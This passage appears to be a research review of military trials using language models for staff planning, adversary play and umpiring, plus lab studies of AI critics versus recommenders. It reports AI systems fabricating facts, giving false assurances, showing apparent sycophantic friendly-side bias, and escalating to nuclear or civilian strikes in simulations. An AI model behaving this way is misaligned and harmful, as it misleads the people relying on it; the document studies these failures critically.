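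The US Army's Command and General Staff College ran a trial that, unlike the Marine Corps exercises, had a comparison group. Fourteen students carried out mission analysis in the ordinary way, while two others built AI agents on Palantir's Vantage platform and used them to produce the same briefing. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) reports that the larger group took about five hours and the pair took two, including an hour to set up the agents. If all 14 students worked throughout, their analysis took about 70 hours of labour, compared with four for the pair.

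Weist and Kepley rated the AI briefing at 60 per cent "equivalence" to the human one, or 90 per cent excluding the slides that relied on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. A score of 100 per cent meant an exact match. This is a strange standard for a critic, because a briefing that identified a danger the 14 students had missed would score lower for it. Weist and Kepley also credit the agents with revealing hidden assumptions, but give no example.

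The AI briefing left out risk assessments, and Weist and Kepley traced the omission to gaps in the agents' instructions. The omission is easy to fix once noticed, and the students had a complete human briefing for comparison. A staff that relied on the agents alone would have had to notice it without that briefing.

### Two July events at the Army War College

The US Army War College has published some of the most critical accounts of language models in planning. In a week-long war game in May 2025, its researchers used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. They found that it estimated movement times without calculating them, could not reason about geography, and lost earlier exchanges unless users managed its memory. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) adds that these faults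 remained because the programme paying for the licences could not fund improvements.

On 18 July 2025, officers on a course for theater army staffs, which support operations across a region, played a game set in the Pacific. The organisers had discouraged one team from using the AI system Donovan at the outset because of what they had seen in earlier games. As soon as the rules allowed, the players asked Donovan for solutions. Its first recommendation looked valid but ignored limits on resources, and the team took 30 minutes of play to realise this. Even then, one player deferred to the system, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write in *AI Command and Staff* (2026) that the episode delayed the team's adjustments and nearly made it lose the game.

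The players on this team anchored on the first plan they saw, which could also have happened if a colonel had written it. One player kept defending the plan after the team had found its fault, which is closer to automation bias. Using the model as a critic might have prevented the anchoring, but a player who defers to the model could defend a bad objection just as persistently.

The other event, on 1 July, was a crisis exercise in which students on the basic course for Army strategists had to propose US policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. Near the end, the lead facilitator remarked that student proposals had stopped addressing Taiwan since it had dropped out of the news. This group had also omitted it, and Donovan had not raised it. Taiwan did not appear in the scenario or the students' papers.

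Donovan failed as a critic here, because the omission of Taiwan was one of the blind spots that Gerber wants red teams to find. If the students had discussed Taiwan themselves, Donovan's omission would not have mattered, but they had all left it out too and needed a critic to raise it. The students were not simply copying the model, since their final policy was far less aggressive than its initial recommendation. They could argue with what it proposed, but its output gave them no reason to consider Taiwan.

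The facilitator noticed the gap by comparing the group with earlier ones, which Donovan could not do. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that language models can only extend patterns from past data and cannot reason about situations without precedent, so no amount of prompting would have produced the missing insight. The case does not support so strong a claim, because Taiwan's importance to relations between China and the United States is not a new idea, and any large model's training text discusses it at length. More likely, Donovan kept to the subjects its users had raised. Asking it which countries and interests the proposal left out would have been a simple test of this, but Wilcox and Metcalf do not report trying one.

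They describe their evidence as anecdotal, and part of it is out of date. OpenAI has since superseded GPT-4o with much more capable models, so the exercise is weak evidence of what a model would overlook in late 2026. Litvak's test still supports the narrower worry that models miss omissions, since newer systems missed them too. The example of the player who deferred to the model is still relevant, because people have more reason to defer to a better model.

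### Live campaign planning in Japan

Planners at U.S. Forces Japan found it useful to have a language model question them while they worked on a real campaign plan. They needed to describe what their headquarters was for, because it deals with military readiness, the alliance, policy and diplomacy at the same time. They did much of the work on classified networks, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet through a military system called Maven.

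In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, Denzel (2026) describes how the model produced one tidy account of the headquarters' purpose after another. Each failed in a different place, usually because it made one role subordinate to another. The planners studied these failures and recommended that the commander accept three separate roles instead of forcing them into one.

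Here the staff criticised drafts written by the model. A staff that sees several rival accounts in a morning is less likely to anchor on the first, and people don't mind criticising a draft that a machine wrote in a minute. Denzel warns that the method takes discipline, because he has seen staffs accept a coherent AI recommendation in place of a decision. This is one planner's account of his own team's work, and officers who dealt with all those roles every day might have reached the same conclusion without the model.

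### An assistant under time pressure

In the most carefully measured of these trials, CAE, a simulation and training company, worked with the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) to test an AI assistant for course-of-action analysis. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. The ten participants were CAE employees rather than military planners, and none reported any military experience. Each protected a simulated site with a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. They had to investigate each threat and then send the right units to resolve it.

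Every participant did the task four times, in an order that the researchers varied. Two runs had five threats that came one after another, and two had fourteen that could overlap. At each level of difficulty, participants worked once with the assistant and once without it. The assistant used OpenAI's o1 to write an overall plan at the start, o1-mini to suggest the next step as events unfolded, and GPT-4o to answer questions.

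The researchers recorded how many threats people investigated and resolved, how quickly they did so, and where they looked. Questionnaires covered workload and usability, as well as trust after the runs with AI. Some of the paper's variance statistics do not match their reported probabilities, so its pairwise comparisons between conditions are safer to rely on.

The assistant did not help participants. They investigated 83.6 per cent of the fourteen threats alone and 67.1 per cent with the assistant, a difference of about two threats. They resolved roughly 42 per cent alone and 41 per cent with it. Price and colleagues describe performance as comparable across conditions, but the drop in investigations was statistically significant.

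A possible reason, based on the eye-tracking data, is that participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's text and about a quarter less time watching the simulation. They rarely gained much from the text, since they asked only about one substantive question per run on average.

The research team judged most of the suggestions credible, but the assistant also made things up. It placed the main entrance on the north side of the site, where there was water. When someone asked whether more armed units could go to a threat, it replied that there were more, although its instructions listed only one. A planner who asks a model a leading question about reserves may get a similar false assurance.

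The task was simple enough that people may not have needed advice, and they had to learn the simulation and the assistant at the same time. The assistant also recommended actions during an emergency instead of criticising them. Even so, reading takes time whether the text contains advice or objections. The staff at the river have time to read six objections on the first evening, but not while the first battalion is crossing.

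### The case from Nellis

The best argument for letting a machine write the options comes from the US Air Force's third Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH 3). It took place in September 2025 at an unclassified site in Las Vegas that belongs to a unit at Nellis Air Force Base. Six companies and one in-house team brought software tools, and operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom took part. The problems included planning an airstrike, finding new bases for aircraft and protecting a disabled Navy vessel.

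Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives a viability rating of 97 per cent to the best tool alone, against 48 per cent for the options that people took far longer to produce. On these figures, a staff that insists on building its own options and uses the machine only for criticism works more slowly and gets more of the options wrong.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, gave most of the caveats himself in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given the operators unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of documents, but the operators had to remember what they had read, while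 the best tool benefited from its vendor's preparation. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

The headline comparison also sets the best of several tools against the average for the operators, which would favour the tools even if the two groups were equally good. Henley gives no scores for the other tools or for the best human team.

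The tools did less well in DASH 2, an earlier sprint the same year. They produced ten options in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes, but Major General Robert Claude told reporters that not all of the tools' options were viable. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he described the errors as subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. The DASH 3 simulation could not fully represent weather, so people added its effects by hand. The DASH 3 tools may therefore have faced less of this problem.

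Options produced that quickly, but with subtle errors, need a critic to check them. If an officer needs five minutes to check each option, ten options take 50 minutes, three times as long as the human staff spent writing their own. A second model might shorten the checking, but only if it detects errors such as relying on a sensor that cannot see through cloud.

Differences in tools and tasks may explain why the results from Nellis and Fort Polk differed. The DASH tools were purpose-built and worked from prepared tables of missiles, jammers and their chances of success. The brigade used general language models loaded with doctrine, and its plans depended on terrain. Software may well be better than people at combining known quantities such as fuel, range and timing, but still be poor at judging where to place a battalion.

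Richards and Arrington see the Nellis result as a reason to consider smaller headquarters with more expertise per officer, and they want the Pentagon to try the idea in one headquarters first. They worry that a small staff would cope badly with losing people or communications. It would also have fewer people to notice a missed check, such as the phone call nobody made about the bridges.

### Comparison groups, judges and trust

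The trials differ most in what they compared the model with, who judged the result and what they recorded about trust.

| Trial | Comparison | Who judged the result | Evidence on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Polk | None | The brigade's own officers | None |
| Marine Corps college | None without the tool | A faculty member and a graduate | None reported |
| Army staff college | 14 students without agents | No outside judges reported | None |
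| Army War College | None reported | The college's researchers | One player's remark |
| U.S. Forces Japan | None | One of the planners | None |
| CAE and Dstl | The same people without the assistant | Simulation logs and the research team | Questionnaire |
| Nellis | Human operators | The Air Force | Operators' remarks |

People who had built, bought or used the system wrote most of these reports. The War College still published its failures, and CAE found no benefit from its own assistant. But the writers' involvement affects which events get published, because a player who says "The machine said it was okay" makes a better story than a team that quietly ignores a bad recommendation.

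None of the trials measured calibrated trust, which would require a record of when the model was right. CAE and Dstl came closest. Participants' average trust score fell from 70.0 points with five threats to 52.5 with fourteen, but Price and colleagues judged the assistant's credibility informally and did not score its accuracy in each condition. The fall may have been justified, because the assistant did not know where the units were, and this matters more when several threats require a response at once. Henley writes that trust in AI "steadily increased" at Nellis and quotes a lieutenant whose trust grew even though the outputs "weren't perfect", but neither remark shows whether the tools were reliable enough to justify that trust.

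Breaking Defense has reported on a more rigorous military trial, which tested an AI logistics tool in GIDE, a series of US experiments that link several commands. One team of staff officers used the tool, another worked in the traditional way, and the assessors did not know which team had produced which output.

The same design would suit the executive officer's questions at Fort Polk. Two staffs could plan from the same order. One would use questions from a model in its synchronisation meeting, and the other would use questions that its executive officer had written unaided in the same amount of time. Judges who did not know how each staff had worked could then count the serious faults left in the final plans. If the second staff had no questions, the trial would show only that asking questions helps.

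## Military trials in which a model played the adversary

A staff can also have a language model play the enemy against its plan. In 2026, instructors and students at the US Army's Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth published accounts of three exercises in which a model controlled the enemy or reported the enemy's actions. The model also judged the results of the fighting.

### Enemy and umpire

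So that the model can play the enemy, the staff gives it handbooks on enemy weapons and tactics, a statement of the enemy's aims, and the scenario's orders and maps. At the river, the staff might enter its first action as "leading battalion crosses in the north at 0700". The model, playing the enemy commander, shells the exit track and moves a reserve company towards it. The staff counters by firing on the enemy's guns, and the umpire decides how many vehicles have survived.

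An umpire has to know both sides' plans, but an enemy commander on the far bank would know only what enemy scouts had seen. If one model plays both roles in the same conversation, its enemy commander can react to things a real one would not know, such as when the bridging will arrive. The accounts from Fort Leavenworth do not describe any means of keeping the umpire's information from the enemy commander.

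Using one model as both enemy and umpire also hides mistakes. Suppose the model wrongly treats the northern site as out of range of the enemy's artillery. As the enemy it will not fire, as the umpire it will record no losses, and nobody in the room will have a reason to object. An intelligence officer playing the enemy might have fired anyway and disputed the umpire's ruling. Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that even human umpires are dominant players, and that treating them as impartial controllers makes the results unreliable when a game explores unfamiliar problems.

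Humans did more of the umpiring in the Army War College exercise that Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield describe in War Room. Student teams played both China and the United States in a war over Taiwan, and each team saw only the opposing forces it would realistically have detected. Faculty decided the results of large battles. A model then wrote the loss reports, which instructors had to edit because it sometimes made things up. The model also recommended outcomes for the teams' wider plans, and in this first version the faculty let it choose the criteria.

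The Prussian *Kriegsspiel* of the 1820s used tables and dice, but many umpires later turned to their own judgement because the rules were too slow. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, tested how much freedom to give AI umpires, using 378 player actions from nine scripted games about a computer security incident. Each action had a fixed die roll, and the umpire set the number that the roll had to reach. Running the model again changed 14 to 16 per cent of the outcomes when it set that number freely, but only 3 to 6 per cent when it started from a rulebook figure and adjusted it.

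A staff that checked only whether its own side won a reasonable share of fights could easily miss such changes. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results, but the total number of successes changed by only eight because most of the reversals cancelled out. Epstein measured how stable the rulings were but could not tell which were correct, and the games involved no combat. Still, the results are a reason to give a model playing the enemy only the scouts' reports, and to have an officer rule on each exchange from fixed tables.

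### The disputed turn

Weist, Kepley and Musgrove describe one of the college's wargames in *Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, February 2026). They used a model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and gave it doctrine, the operation order and handbooks on both sides' capabilities. They instructed it to act as an impartial adjudicator, but it also worked out how the enemy would react.

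The staff wargamed two courses of action. For the first, officers gave the model a detailed prompt that listed every friendly action by function. The results consistently favoured friendly forces, and officers often had to correct them. For the second, they ran two copies of the model side by side, giving one the same kind of detailed prompt and the other only the main effort and key tasks. The staff found that the simpler prompt produced far more realistic results.

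Weist and colleagues suggest that too much detail kept the model from reasoning independently. The bias could also have arisen because the detail was all about one side. A page on what friendly guns, engineers and aircraft will do, with nothing comparable about the enemy, gives a model many reasons to predict friendly success. Sycophancy could add to the effect, since such a prompt makes it obvious which side the user is on. The staff could have tested these explanations by adding an equally detailed list of enemy actions. If the bias had then disappeared, the imbalance would have been a likelier cause than the amount of detail.

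In the third turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to fix an enemy force of more than five, which means preventing it from moving elsewhere. The model reported that the battalion kept 75 per cent of its combat power while the enemy fell to 40 per cent. The officers thought this too optimistic and asked for the reasoning. The model replied that close air support, attack helicopters and artillery were all fully available, and that it had applied the effects given in its doctrinal tables. The officers then realised that they had been assuming, without saying so, that this support would achieve little. They ran the turn again with weaker support:

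| Artillery | Close air support | Friendly combat power left |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Effective | Marginal | 70% |
| Marginal | Effective | 65% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

The officers had never written their assumption down, so a check of the plan's text might have missed it. An argument about a number revealed it. The staff could then ask whether the aircraft would be overhead at that hour and whether enemy air defences would let them operate. The model did not have to be right, because a wrong figure from a captain could have started the same discussion.

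Weist and colleagues go further and write that the reruns "proved that the AI's initial logic was sound". Friendly losses did rise as support weakened, as they should. But a model that overstated friendly strength by 15 percentage points every time would produce the same pattern. The true figures would then be 60, 55, 50 and 40 per cent, in the same order as in the table. In the first case, a commander who trusted the model would expect the battalion to lose 25 per cent of its strength, but it would lose 40 per cent.

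Even the evidence of consistency is thin, because every rerun changed the inputs and Weist and colleagues do not report rerunning the original turn unchanged. If the same inputs gave 70 per cent one time and 80 the next, the five-point difference between weak artillery and weak air support could be random variation. To test accuracy, they would have needed to compare the model's results with outside data, such as the recorded losses from a similar fight at a training centre.

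The two main findings are also in tension. The evidence for simpler prompts is that officers found the results more realistic, but the third turn showed that their sense of realism had misled them.

### Nine turns on 12 November

In a larger exercise at the college on 12 November 2025, officers who thought the model too optimistic overruled it. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) reports that 32 students in two groups played nine full turns in the day, compared with about two in an ordinary game with dice. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), written by the instructors and students who ran the exercise, gives more detail and puts the playing time at under three hours.

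The students commanded a joint task force in the Indo-Pacific against an enemy with many missiles. They entered each unit's task and grid reference in a spreadsheet, because language models handle geography badly. The model returned a report of 800 to 1,200 words on what had happened, including losses, fuel stocks and new intelligence. Officers took 60 to 90 seconds to check the report and ask for clarification before starting the next cycle.

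The organisers say that the model increased the number of turns fivefold, but their wording suggests that nine was the total for both groups. If so, each group played four or five turns, a little more than twice the two turns that the fastest groups without AI completed in the same time. The organisers equate the nine turns with 900 ordinary ones because the model ran hundreds of random trials within each turn. Those trials show how much luck affects an exchange, but not what would happen if the enemy commander chose a different action.

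Officers intervened repeatedly, and several of their corrections made the game harder for the friendly side. They revised optimistic estimates of losses and made the enemy more lethal when the model underestimated the size of the enemy's missile salvos. Earlier versions of the system had shown "unacceptable Blue bias", meaning bias toward the friendly side. The detailed prompts in the other wargame produced the same fault, which is serious in an opponent because a bad plan will pass a test against an enemy that is too weak.

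In the disputed turn, officers who objected to the model's optimism decided that they had been wrong, while on 12 November they decided that the model was wrong. Both decisions may have been correct, but the officers based them on tables that were already part of the game, and no outside evidence showed whose estimate was closer.

The day's best example of a useful warning came in the sixth turn, when the model reported a fuel shortage at a staging base that the supply planners had not noticed. It found the shortage by keeping track of supplies, not by playing the enemy. The organisers also say that the groups with AI identified 40 per cent more risks and alternative developments than the others, but they do not say who counted them or how. A group that plays more turns would probably find more risks even without AI.

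### A simulated headquarters and a proposal

*AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Weist, Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports a two-week trial in which a model stood in for the corps above a division. Sixty-one students acted as the division's staff in an exercise that included a river crossing. The corps cell was one medical service officer with limited targeting experience. The model supplied updates, damage assessments and reports on the enemy that this officer could not have produced alone. For example, it reported new rocket launchers near the crossing sites, and the students' intelligence cell had to look for them.

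The staff fed the model's summaries back into it. By the third day, it was predicting the enemy's order of march, pace and objectives five days ahead, which Weist calls part of the exercise's most significant discovery. But the model was also generating the enemy's actions, so its forecasts could come true merely because those actions were consistent with its earlier summaries, which would not constrain a real enemy.

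The intelligence and executive summaries grew from about three pages in earlier years to an average of 20. Weist warns that such exercises can yield "voluminous but shallow products", and that officers short of time may accept invented damage reports. The trial had no comparison group, but it gives some evidence that a model can supply an exercise with events when instructors are scarce, which is much easier than imitating a particular enemy.

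In *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, Garinet and Murphy (2026) argue that officers who train against scripted opponents learn to recognise the exercise's pattern instead of adapting to a thinking enemy. They report no trial. Because good human opponents require experienced people and long preparation, they want AI to generate adaptive ones, with instructors still in charge and the results continually evaluated. Their criticism of scripted exercises is reasonable, but it does not show that a language model would behave less predictably than a script and more like an enemy, which researchers have begun to test.

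### How closely a simulated enemy resembles a real one

The first studies to compare models with human players used models that are now obsolete. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave 107 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulate similar teams. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for eight. The simulated players rarely disagreed with one another, and describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they did. If a model playing the adversary had the same defect, telling it that the opposing general was cautious would make little difference to how it played.

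*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an experiment from the same period in which five models played countries through a 14-day crisis. All five were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in it.

Newer models do not match people closely either. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with students at American universities in four crisis games. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

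Part of this fall may come from the procedure. The students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, whereas under the published prompt, each model chose for both rounds at once. The students were also an imperfect standard, because some were playing Russia or China, and a model that matched them perfectly would have reproduced American students' idea of those governments.

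The models' explanations in Solopova and colleagues' games contained little adversarial reasoning and mostly concerned stability, cooperation and reducing risk. Yet every model chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. A staff that judged its simulated enemy by these explanations could underestimate how severe its actions were.

How the enemy behaves also depends on the model and the scenario. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crises against one another or against themselves. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of its eight games with one, because it became far more willing to escalate when time was running out. The games with deadlines had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, a staff could easily mention in a prompt that the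 enemy must hold until nightfall without realising that this might change how the model plays the enemy.

No model in Payne's games chose any of the eight options for making a concession, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. When the models de-escalated, they only reduced the level of violence. Real leaders sometimes concede, as Nikita Khrushchev did when he withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962. A simulated opponent that never conceded would have prepared Kennedy's advisers badly for that. Payne had no human players for comparison, and argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

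Picking a model for its price or speed can also change how ruthless the simulated enemy is. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts with three models that newer ones have since overtaken. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. The models also became more tolerant of civilian harm as the crises went on.

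A model's country of origin may also matter. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play six parties, including Russia, in a crisis over Greenland. They used the models' choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to power, fairness and norms, and found that Chinese models weighted power differently from Western ones. This does not show that either group resembles the People's Liberation Army, so it is not by itself a reason for a staff to use a Chinese model to play a Chinese enemy.

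The language a model is prompted in or reasons in can greatly change its decisions. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a game in which one fictional country could destroy another without risk of retaliation. When the first country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched its weapons in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a further test with the prompt kept in English, the model launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. This suggests that some models, if they reason in English, will play a foreign commander using associations drawn from English-language writing. Because the countries were fictional, the results do not show how Japanese leaders would act.

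Some models also play the same way every time. In Touchent's game, GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 English runs of each of three scenarios, including the one it was already winning. A staff that played this opponent 30 times would learn little more about the enemy's options than it did from the first game. This weakens the case for using a model to play many more turns.

None of these studies compared a model with officers from the country it was playing. The opposing force at Fort Polk would be a more practical benchmark, because it is a thinking opponent whose decisions observers can record. Before each of the force's moves, a model and a group of intelligence officers could use the same information to predict the move. Because the opposing force is American, a good score would not show that a model can imitate a Russian staff, but a score well below the officers' would be a strong reason not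 to use the model for that purpose.

### Whether a plausible enemy is good enough

A supporter of using models as the adversary could reply that human role-players have the same weakness, since the intelligence officer who plays the enemy has never commanded enemy forces either. On this view, the opponent only has to be plausible enough to make the staff think. The disputed turn supports this, because the officers learned something about their plan from a figure that nobody had verified.

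The contrary view is that a model does harm when it plays the enemy convincingly but wrongly. An expert group on wargaming, whose work Epstein cites, distinguishes valid games from ones that only look sound and so mislead decision-makers. A model's tables of losses look more authoritative than a captain's guess, even when they are no more accurate.

Repeated practice against a model can make the error worse. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns. Gemini cited this restraint when it predicted that the next attack would be conventional, but GPT-5.2 then chose a large nuclear strike. Officers who trained repeatedly against one model could learn its habits in the same way and carry those expectations into a real campaign. Garinet and Murphy see the same problem in scripted exercises, but officers training against a model would not know that they had been following a script.

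Both views can be right, because they concern different uses of the game. If the simulated enemy finds a way to attack the plan, the staff can check whether the guns have the range and whether the road will carry the vehicles. If so, the weakness is real, even if this particular enemy might never exploit it. But if the model does not make an attack, that is only weak evidence that the plan is safe from it, because the omission may come from the model's training or the wording of the prompt. The brigade could reasonably open another exit track because the simulated enemy shelled the first one, but it should not leave the southern road unguarded just because the simulated enemy never used it.

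## Experiments comparing a critic with a recommender

None of the military trials recorded whether officers believed a model's objections or recommendations more when they were right than when they were wrong. Laboratory researchers have come closer to measuring this, but with civilians and on tasks very different from war planning, such as sorting news stories and answering physics questions.

Appropriate reliance, in a definition quoted by Raees and Papangelis, is the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. A critic that only makes people more suspicious does not meet this standard, because they will reject more good advice along with the bad.

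### Thinking before seeing advice

In 2021, before chatbots became common, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its advice, for example by withholding the advice until they give their own answer. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), people in the experiment made decisions about nutrition with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong, and cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that it did not help everyone equally, since people who dislike effortful thinking were more likely to over-rely.

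Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, went further and proposed dropping the recommendation. In "evaluative AI", also called hypothesis-driven support, the person chooses which hypotheses to examine and the machine supplies evidence for and against each. At the river, the intelligence officer might request the evidence for and against the enemy's reserves being in the south, then do the same for the north.

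*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments that compared hypothesis-driven support with a recommendation plus explanation, and with an explanation alone. Compared with recommendations, hypothesis-driven support led to more accurate decisions and less over-reliance, but slightly more under-reliance. It also led to much less under-reliance than an explanation alone. So when the machine's answer was hidden, people did better if they could see the evidence on each option.

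### Three roles for one classifier

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, made the most direct comparison between a critic and a recommender. They had 140 people sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. For each item, participants chose a category, saw the AI's help and then chose again. Each participant worked with the AI in one of three roles:

- The recommender named the category it judged most likely and highlighted words for and against it.
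- The analyser highlighted words for and against every category and marked the two most likely ones, without choosing between them.
- The devil's advocate highlighted words that counted against the participant's own choice and marked one alternative to explore. It did this even when the AI agreed with the participant.

The AI could only sort text into categories, unlike a chatbot, and its criticism consisted of highlighted words. Someone who had chosen "business" might see the word "senator" highlighted, with no argument about why it mattered.

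Ma and colleagues used two classifiers, one right on 90 per cent of the items and the other on 65 per cent, and participants knew which figure applied to theirs. In a pilot, people working alone were right about 80 per cent of the time, so the first classifier was more accurate than they were and the second less accurate.

With the strong classifier, the recommender led to higher final accuracy than either other role. With the weak classifier, the analyser did best, although its lead was statistically significant only over the devil's advocate.

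The devil's advocate changed the kind of mistake people made. With the weak classifier, people over-relied less on the analyser and the devil's advocate than on the recommender, but the devil's advocate also increased under-reliance. With the strong classifier, the devil's advocate led to less over-reliance than the analyser, and the recommender led to the least under-reliance. People who had to defend every choice abandoned some correct ones.

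The over-reliance result for the strong classifier is less reliable than it looks. The classifier was right on 90 per cent of the 20 items, and so wrong on only two, which means each participant's over-reliance rate could only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Each group also had only slightly more than 20 people. The weak classifier was wrong on seven items, so comparisons of over-reliance on it are more reliable.

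The over-reliance rate is also a poor measure for the devil's advocate, because it never showed people the classifier's prediction. A participant could make the same mistake about a story as the classifier without having followed its advice. The lower rate means that people made fewer mistakes on the items the AI got wrong, which is useful, but it doesn't show that they could tell a good objection from a bad one.

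Every participant also chose a category before seeing any help, which is a form of cognitive forcing, so the recommender may have done less harm than it would in ordinary use. The Army War College team that anchored on Donovan's first plan did not have this safeguard.

Participants were reluctant to keep working with the devil's advocate, whether the AI was strong or weak. With the strong classifier, they also trusted the devil's advocate less than the other two roles, even though all three used the same classifier. If trust had depended only on the classifier's reliability, the three roles would have scored about the same. Participants may have been rating how helpful the assistance was, which is reasonable but different from calibrated trust.

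### Criticising a person's own reasoning

In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a large language model, GPT-4o, and a more realistic task. Twenty-one people, most with investing experience, built a portfolio for an imaginary cautious investor from 31 funds and revised it twice as the invented market changed. They worked alone at first, then used two assistants in turn, in random order. At the press of a button, one assistant recommended funds to buy or sell. The other, ExtendAI, asked people to write out their plan and reasons, then inserted feedback into their text. It pointed out problems such as overlapping funds, but avoided recommending specific funds.

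ExtendAI was a gentle critic because it was instructed to improve the person's reasoning rather than attack it. People took about 17 and a half minutes on average with ExtendAI, nearly half of it spent writing their reasons, compared with eight and a half minutes with the recommender.

The recommender had more influence on what people did. It had suggested 45 per cent of the trades people made while using it, whereas only 23 per cent of the trades made with ExtendAI departed from the person's written plan. These figures are not strictly comparable, because some people might have made the recommended trades anyway. Both assistants led people to spread their money more widely, ExtendAI slightly more across countries and the recommender slightly more across industries.

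Eighteen of the 21 participants felt confident in the decision they had made with the recommender, but only nine were satisfied once they saw how the portfolio had performed. With ExtendAI, 14 were confident and 14 were satisfied. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that the gap for the recommender may be a form of over-reliance. This is the study's best sign that criticism keeps people's confidence closer to the quality of their decisions. But satisfaction depended on invented prices, the sample was small, and the researchers reported only descriptive statistics.

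Earlier studies of simple tasks had found that people prefer the assistant that demands less effort, but in this study 11 participants preferred the recommender and ten preferred ExtendAI. Some found writing out their reasons a nuisance, while others said it stopped them from investing on a feeling. People got the most from the feedback when their ideas were still half-formed. Those who had already worked out a strategy tended to keep it, and one said that feedback at that stage seems like noise. A military staff that consults the critic only after polishing its plan may also get less from the feedback.

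A model can also criticise another AI's suggestions. In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested this with 24 people drawing up shortlists from a table of data. An AI suggested factors for ranking the candidates. For one group, each suggestion came with a "provocation" of no more than two sentences that described its risks, biases or limits, or offered an alternative. In an invented example, a suggestion to rank job applicants by years of experience might carry a warning that this would penalise people who took time off to raise children.

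Drosos and colleagues found that provocations could prompt people to think critically about both the suggestions and their own reasoning. They mainly wanted to understand that experience, and more thinking does not always produce a better shortlist. The effect of provocations also depended on how urgent and important the task was, how expert the person was, whether the provocation pointed to something the person could do, and how responsible the person felt for the result. A brigade staff has a lot of responsibility for its plan but very little time to consider provocations.

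The wording of the provocation probably matters too. In *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations*, von Davier and Forlizzi (2026) drew on two tools of their own, one for interpreting art and one for AI privacy, to argue for field-specific questions that adapt to the user's expertise. For a staff plan, that could mean asking "Who confirmed the bridging for 0400?" instead of "Have you considered logistics?", which is easy to dismiss. Their evidence comes from observation and user feedback, so it supports trying such questions but doesn't prove that they work.

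### Recommendations and the standard of evidence

Two designs can produce equally accurate decisions and very different mistakes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared them using signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how much evidence they want before saying yes. The theory uses two formulas:

- Sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)
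- Threshold: c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of true cases a person accepts, and F is the share of false cases they accept. Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A higher c means the person demands more evidence.

In an invented example, one officer approves 70 per cent of sound plans and 20 per cent of flawed ones. A second approves 80 per cent of sound plans and 30 per cent of flawed ones. If half the plans are flawed, both officers are right 75 per cent of the time. Both also have a sensitivity of about 1.37. But the second officer has a lower threshold for approving a plan, −0.16 compared with 0.16, and so sends more flawed plans to the battalions.

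Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. A control group worked without AI. Three groups received recommendations, one with no further help, one with an explanation, and one with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. GPT-4 produced the AI material in advance and was right 70 per cent of the time.

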